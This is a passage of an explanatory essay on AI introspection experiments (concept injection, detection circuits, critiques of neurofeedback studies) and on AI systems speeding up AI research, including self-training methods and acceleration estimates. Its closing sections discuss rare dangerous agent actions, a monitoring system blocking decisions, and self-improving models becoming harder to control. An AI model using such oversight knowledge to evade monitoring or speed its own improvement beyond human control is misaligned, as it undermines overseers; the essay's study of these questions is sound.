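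Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models Lindsey tested, were generally the best at detecting their own internal states. But among the others, more capable models weren't reliably better at it. Newer models may behave differently.

### Noticing without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of injections, counting only coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B between 4.3 and 31.7 per cent. Neither model claimed to detect an injection in a few dozen trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time, and Llama at most 12.9 per cent.

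Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Qwen said "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases where it named a wrong concept. If the models had partly recognised the injected concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to the right answers, such as "cake" for "bread".

Three further results suggest that the models use different mechanisms to detect an injection and to name the injected concept. Mentioning the concept earlier in the conversation helped the models name it more than it helped them detect the injection. When the researchers stopped injecting just before Qwen replied, it detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been made at later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones could take over 40.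 Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess the concept, and that they guess correctly when the injection itself pushes them towards the word.

Some apparent detections may just reflect a greater willingness to say yes. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been. Even at a layer where Qwen reported its own injections more often than another model's, it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these false claims, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the highest detection rates suggest.

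### Detection that depends on the prompt

An injection that continues while the model answers might influence the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) therefore injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model could detect the injection only through some of the results that a transformer stores when it processes earlier text.

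At first the model seemed to detect almost nothing. Its probability of answering yes was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a summary of Lindsey's findings to the prompt and a document explaining how a transformer can use its earlier activations. The probability rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection but only 0.8 per cent without one.

Other results suggest that the model did not use an explanation of its own design to examine itself. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had retrained the model's weights worked about as well as the correct description. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient did better than either in most conditions. The vague question did best when the document was meaningless filler, with an average accuracy of 84 per cent across trials with and without an injection. In Llama-3.3-70B,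 the document about transformers lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So the document probably made Qwen more likely to report a signal it already had, without improving its ability to find one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found such a signal by applying the network's final output step to its middle layers, a method called the logit lens. With the document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply. Lederman and Mahowald also found that the probability of "yes" was raised in their models' middle layers on trials where the final answer was "no". A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain no sign of the injection.

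Qwen's middle layers also contained information about which of nine concepts it had received. Under the best prompt, the researchers could recover 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine candidates to three. Using the logit lens, they identified programming 99.9 per cent of the time, but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

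### The circuit behind a detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of these reports in Gemma3-27B. It found that the model answers "No" by default because features called gates push it towards that answer when nothing has been injected. A very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger and reduce the gates' activity. If they reduce it enough, the model can answer "Yes".

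A simplified version shows why the circuit has two stages. Suppose that s is the strength of an injection along some direction, and that one evidence carrier responds to positive values and another to negative ones. The gate's activation could then be

g = 10 − 2 × (ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s)) = 10 − 2|s|.

g is 10 without an injection and 2 with an injection of strength 4 or −4. The circuit can therefore detect an injection in either direction, which it couldn't do by checking whether a single quantity had gone up. In the real model, some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms in the case of "granite", and others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic.

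To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but set the main gates to the values they would have had without an injection. The share of injections the model detected fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also started the model's reply with the claim that it had detected a thought, so that it only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates then had much less effect, with the share of concepts named correctly falling from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injection and naming the concept are largely separate.

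The ability to detect injections develops late in training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared when the model learned from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Imitating good answers alone didn't produce it. The pairs didn't need to cover any particular subject, so models seem to acquire the ability as a by-product of learning something else.

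Detection rates can be much higher than Lindsey's 20 per cent. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations connected with refusing requests, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a list of numbers that, when added at one layer, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They cite a study by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa in which a specially trained model detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections.

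Researchers found the gates and evidence carriers by studying the network from outside. Gemma's answers gave at most a yes or no and a guess at the injected concept. Gemma can use this circuit to report an injection without knowing the circuit exists.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. Their first condition is privileged access, meaning that the input alone could not explain the report. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my usual state has been altered". They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a threshold. Such a program could be highly reliable without representing its activations as its own internal states.

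They first tested the neurofeedback studies, named after a technique in which people watch readings of their own brain activity. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label computed from the model's own activations. After enough examples, the models could predict the labels of new sentences. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could monitor their activations.

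But the labels came from a direction that separated ethical from unethical behaviour, so a model could have learned to predict them just by judging the behaviour. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before finding the direction. The new direction still measured a real quantity in the model's activations but had no obvious meaning, and the model's predictions became little better than always choosing the more common label.

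In another version, Ji-An and colleagues took the labels from the directions along which activations varied most. Singh and colleagues could predict these labels at least as well as the model did, using only the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. Predicting them therefore also fails to meet Aoki and colleagues' strict definition of privileged access. The results with shuffled labels show that success on the original task is poor evidence that models have access to their activations. They don't prove that models lack this access, since a model might be able to report meaningful directions but not arbitrary ones.

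A related study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues has the same weakness. In it, models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured what they already knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. Singh and colleagues could predict this at least as well as the models could, using only the two names involved, such as "France" and "Rome".

### Injection or an odd prompt?

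Concept injection meets the first condition, because nothing in the text reveals that anyone has changed the activations. Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting. On some trials they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the model could answer only whether it had received an injection, Gemma-3-27B reported one in 48.5 per cent of the prompt-only trials, but in 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection.

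They then let the models say that someone had manipulated the prompt. These are the answers that Llama-3.1-70B gave with one of the two wordings they tried, in per cent:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

After a real injection, the model was almost as likely to attribute the effect to the prompt as to report an injection. But it reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt, so it may have had some information about which had occurred. With the other wording, it performed close to chance.

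This test may be harder for the models than Lindsey's because it changed activations closer to the input. In their main results, Singh and colleagues used the settings at which each model detected injections most accurately, and these were in early layers, such as layer 2 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. Changing activations that early may be much like changing the words in the input, whereas Lindsey's best layer was two-thirds of the way through the model. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test Claude, because outside researchers can't change its activations. Still, in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the wrong description of the injection worked about as well as the right one, which also suggests that models can't identify what kind of change they are detecting.

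### The case for a functional definition

Defenders of the earlier results can reply that the researchers never claimed to show the strong kind of introspection. For Lindsey, an introspective report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and do so through an internal route rather than the model's earlier output. He adds that the model should represent the fact that it is in that state, but says he has only indirect evidence that models do this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that models can report interventions. Singh and colleagues accept that these researchers define introspection by what it does, and object to reading more into it.

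A functional definition is reasonable because a report can be useful without identifying the cause of a state. A patient who says she feels feverish is reporting something about her body even if she can't tell an infection from heatstroke. To distinguish an injection from a misleading prompt, a model must identify the cause of its state as well as the state itself. Singh and colleagues agree that these are different abilities, and that even passing their test wouldn't prove that a model has second-order representations.

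Macar and colleagues' findings also make some simple explanations less likely. They found that no single direction accounts for detection, and they ruled out the size of the injection pattern. But the circuit they identified is still an anomaly detector, even if a complicated one. It is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states, but much weaker evidence that the model represents those states as its own.

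In judging whether an AI understands its own design, I would give this dispute less weight than how little information the reports contain. Even if we call the ability introspection, it lets the model detect only that something is unusual and sometimes which concept is involved.

### How much a model could report

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported finding a limited set of internal representations that a model can put into words. Concept injection can't show how much of a network's processing these cover, because researchers choose concepts that already have names. Results vary widely even among these concepts. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Gemma detected 242 of Macar and colleagues' 500 concepts at least 32 per cent of the time. The internal patterns for those 242 also tended to strongly favour the concept's name as the next word, so detection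 may be easiest for states that are already close to language.

A model certainly couldn't put all its activations into words as it went along. Suppose it has 60 layers with 4,000 activations each, or 240,000 numbers for every token it processes. If each number held just one bit of information, a full report on one token would take 240,000 bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so the report would need at least

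240,000 / 16.6 ≈ 14,500 tokens.

Writing each of those tokens would produce another 240,000 activations. Much of this information may be redundant or unimportant, and a useful summary could be far shorter, but something has to select what goes into it. A model that reported only the parts that are easy to name could leave out the steps that mattered most.

A model could report its current states perfectly without knowing how its weights produced them. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had reported "a sum near 92" and "a sum ending in 5" while adding 36 and 59, it would still have needed outside study to learn which weights produced those intermediate results.

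## How AI systems are improved in practice

Developers build stronger models without first working out how the existing ones work. Researchers have explained only small parts of any leading language model's weights, yet these models now outperform human experts at several kinds of intellectual work.

### Where models beat experts

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. AI systems have had similar success at persuasion, a very different skill. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that they were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three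 times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Models are weaker at deciding what to try next in open-ended research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, examines 129 moments when an employee working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Researchers at the company showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate model, given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the person had done. It rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion as better 64 per cent of the time.

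That figure overstates the model's overall performance, because the researchers had picked moments when the person went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If four in five of a researcher's moves were strong, these two rates imply that the judge would prefer a model's suggestion on about 29 per cent of all moves.

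AI systems can already surpass humans at particular tasks without understanding their own design. For example, a model can raise more money than a professional canvasser, although neither the model nor its developer can explain how its weights produce the appeal. But some superhuman skills don't make a system much smarter than humans overall. AI systems still lack other skills, such as judging which results to trust and which approaches are dead ends. Explaining a neural network also requires these skills, so a system that acquired them might start to understand itself at about the same time.

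### The improvement cycle

To make a better model, people and AI systems change the training data, the training code or the reward. The reward matters in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple version of the update is

w_new = w_old + η × (R − b) × (∂ log p / ∂w),

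where R is the reward for an attempt, b is the average reward, and p is the probability that the model gave to that attempt.

A training update can be calculated from a reward and a slope, without an explanation of how the model arrived at its answer. Suppose a model with one weight, w, chooses answer A with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, it chooses A half the time. If it chooses A and A is right, it receives a reward of 1, which is 0.5 above the average reward of 0.5. The update multiplies this difference by the slope of log p, which is also 0.5, and by a learning rate of 1. This raises the weight to 0.25, and the model now chooses A about 56 per cent of the time.

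After training, developers measure the new model and keep the changes that helped. Anthropic describes most progress in the field this way: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists more steps: researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. None of these steps requires anyone to explain the weights. An explanation of part of the network could suggest a change worth trying, but so could a published paper or a hunch.

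### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same miniature research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

Suppose one training step takes 100 milliseconds, and the processor spends 40 of them waiting for data. Claude discovers this by timing each part of the code. It changes the code to load the next batch of data while the processor works on the current one. The step now takes 60 milliseconds and the checks still pass, so Claude keeps the change. Next it tries less precise arithmetic, which cuts the time to 25 milliseconds but fails a check, so it goes back to the previous version. A third change passes and cuts the time to 30 milliseconds, making the code more than three times as fast as it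 was at the start.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code in the real task about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Because speedups multiply, six changes that each made the code 1.93 times faster would produce that result. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster, though one with a month might get much further. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs wouldn't speed up by the same factor. Comparing the models is more informative than looking at any single speedup, since they all started from the same code.

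Here Claude did need to understand the training code, which is one of the four things "its own design" can mean. But people write training code to be readable, and the time a processor takes to multiply two matrices hardly depends on what the numbers in them represent. An AI can therefore become very good at improving the process that produces networks like itself without learning anything about the networks.

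### How much of the work AI systems do

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

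1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times faster. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. If coding takes up 70 per cent, the factor is about 2.6. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the non-profit METR, tried several standard economic models and got more than 2 from all of them, on the assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

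*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

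OpenAI claimed in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour, though this figure doesn't measure what they achieved. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

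All these figures come from companies measuring themselves with methods they chose. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Outsiders can rarely check the figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

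METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an outside check. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the researchers' rough estimate that AI use accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

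This result warrants caution. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR also acknowledges that its index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. In informal polls, staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

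Estimates that rely on released models are lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5. He also accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise didn't change. Data from unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, but outsiders can't examine those models.

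Companies can also understate the acceleration of AI development. METR concluded that Anthropic had done so in its public risk report from August, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

AI systems still help mostly by assisting human researchers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. These figures are therefore evidence that people and AI systems together can improve networks that neither can explain, but weaker evidence about what an AI could do alone.

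### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT described SEAL, a method that gives the model a more direct part in changing itself. In one experiment, a language model with 7 billion weights read a short passage and wrote notes on what followed from it. Ordinary training code then trained the model on the notes, and the researchers asked it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. They then trained the model to write more notes like those that led to better answers.

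The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before it trained on the passage. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5 per cent, and adding the model's own first notes raised it to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of learning which notes worked, it reached 47.0 per cent.

The model never saw its weights. It wrote notes, and gradient descent used them to change those weights, much as a student who writes her own flashcards changes her synapses without knowing anything about synapses. Most of the gain probably came from writing good notes and not from any special knowledge of how the model itself learns, because notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model that had no practice at this task, brought the score to 46.3 per cent.

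SEAL also had two problems that a better understanding of the model might have reduced. The researchers could judge a set of notes only by training the model on it and testing the result, which took 30 to 45 seconds each time even for a model of this size. And as the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, and nobody could identify the weights that held the older facts and protect them.

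### Does ignorance of the mechanism slow progress?

So far, AI systems have kept improving even though people don't fully understand how they work. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident and changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most of the work between them is the kind of trial and error that AI systems now do well.

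Approaches that require more understanding have had less practical success. Schlak (2026) explains in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that the proofs Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs are extremely hard to construct. Researchers such as Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia are instead designing systems that experiment on their own code, roughly as scientists do. If that works, an AI could keep improving for a long time without the insight into its own code that Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to have.

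However, progress might have been faster with a good theory of how networks compute. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a way of making cheap steel by blowing air through molten iron. It worked for him, but ironmasters who bought licences got brittle metal, because their ore was rich in phosphorus and his wasn't. Bessemer had developed the process by trial and error, and until chemists identified the cause, nobody could predict which ores it would work with. It took another two decades to find a furnace lining that removed the phosphorus.

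AI developers face a similar problem when they move from small models to large ones. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weaker model's own accuracy and the ceiling is what the stronger model achieves when it trains on correct answers. With a floor of 60 per cent and a ceiling of 80, for example, a result of 70 would score one half. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. An explanation of why the method worked might have let the researchers predict this before they tried it.

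Trial and error also becomes harder when changes affect one another. Testing 20 possible changes one at a time takes 20 training runs, but there are 2^20, or about a million, ways of combining them. Nobody tests them all, so researchers rely on rules of thumb to choose among them. Someone who knew which changes interacted could choose far better. Thousands of AI agents can help with the thinking and coding, but each large run still takes up scarce computing power.

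Keeping whichever change scores best can also mislead researchers. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and researchers try 20 changes that have no effect, testing each on 500 fresh questions. The best of the 20 will score about 64 per cent on average, by luck alone. A second test would reveal the mistake, so the problem is manageable as long as good tests are easy to run.

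Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification is the main gap on the way to autonomous systems. If an AI can't tell whether what it has made is good, its self-improvement may stop after one round. Training code is ideal for trial and error because a timer can show within minutes whether a change made it faster. It takes much longer to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test, so it doesn't show whether a lack of understanding of the weights is holding back progress on other work.

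Understanding a model could also make developers less dependent on imperfect measures. If researchers knew which computation produced a behaviour, they could check whether a change had affected that computation instead of waiting for the behaviour to appear. This already works in a few cases. Astra, for example, found the cause of Qwen's endless loops and fixed it with a small edit, without retraining the model. But current methods explain too little of a large network to replace most tests, so developers still need trial and error.

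The case for needing an explanation is strongest where failures are rare and serious. A model that does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, on tasks that resemble real use. Companies run their agents often enough for such rates to matter. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than one billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total, though not all of them would have done harm.

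Faster improvement gives people less time to find such failures. Anthropic has warned that models that speed up their own development could become harder to understand or control (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. If each model helps to train the next, a fault that the tests miss could spread to later models and grow more common, even if each generation scores higher than the last.
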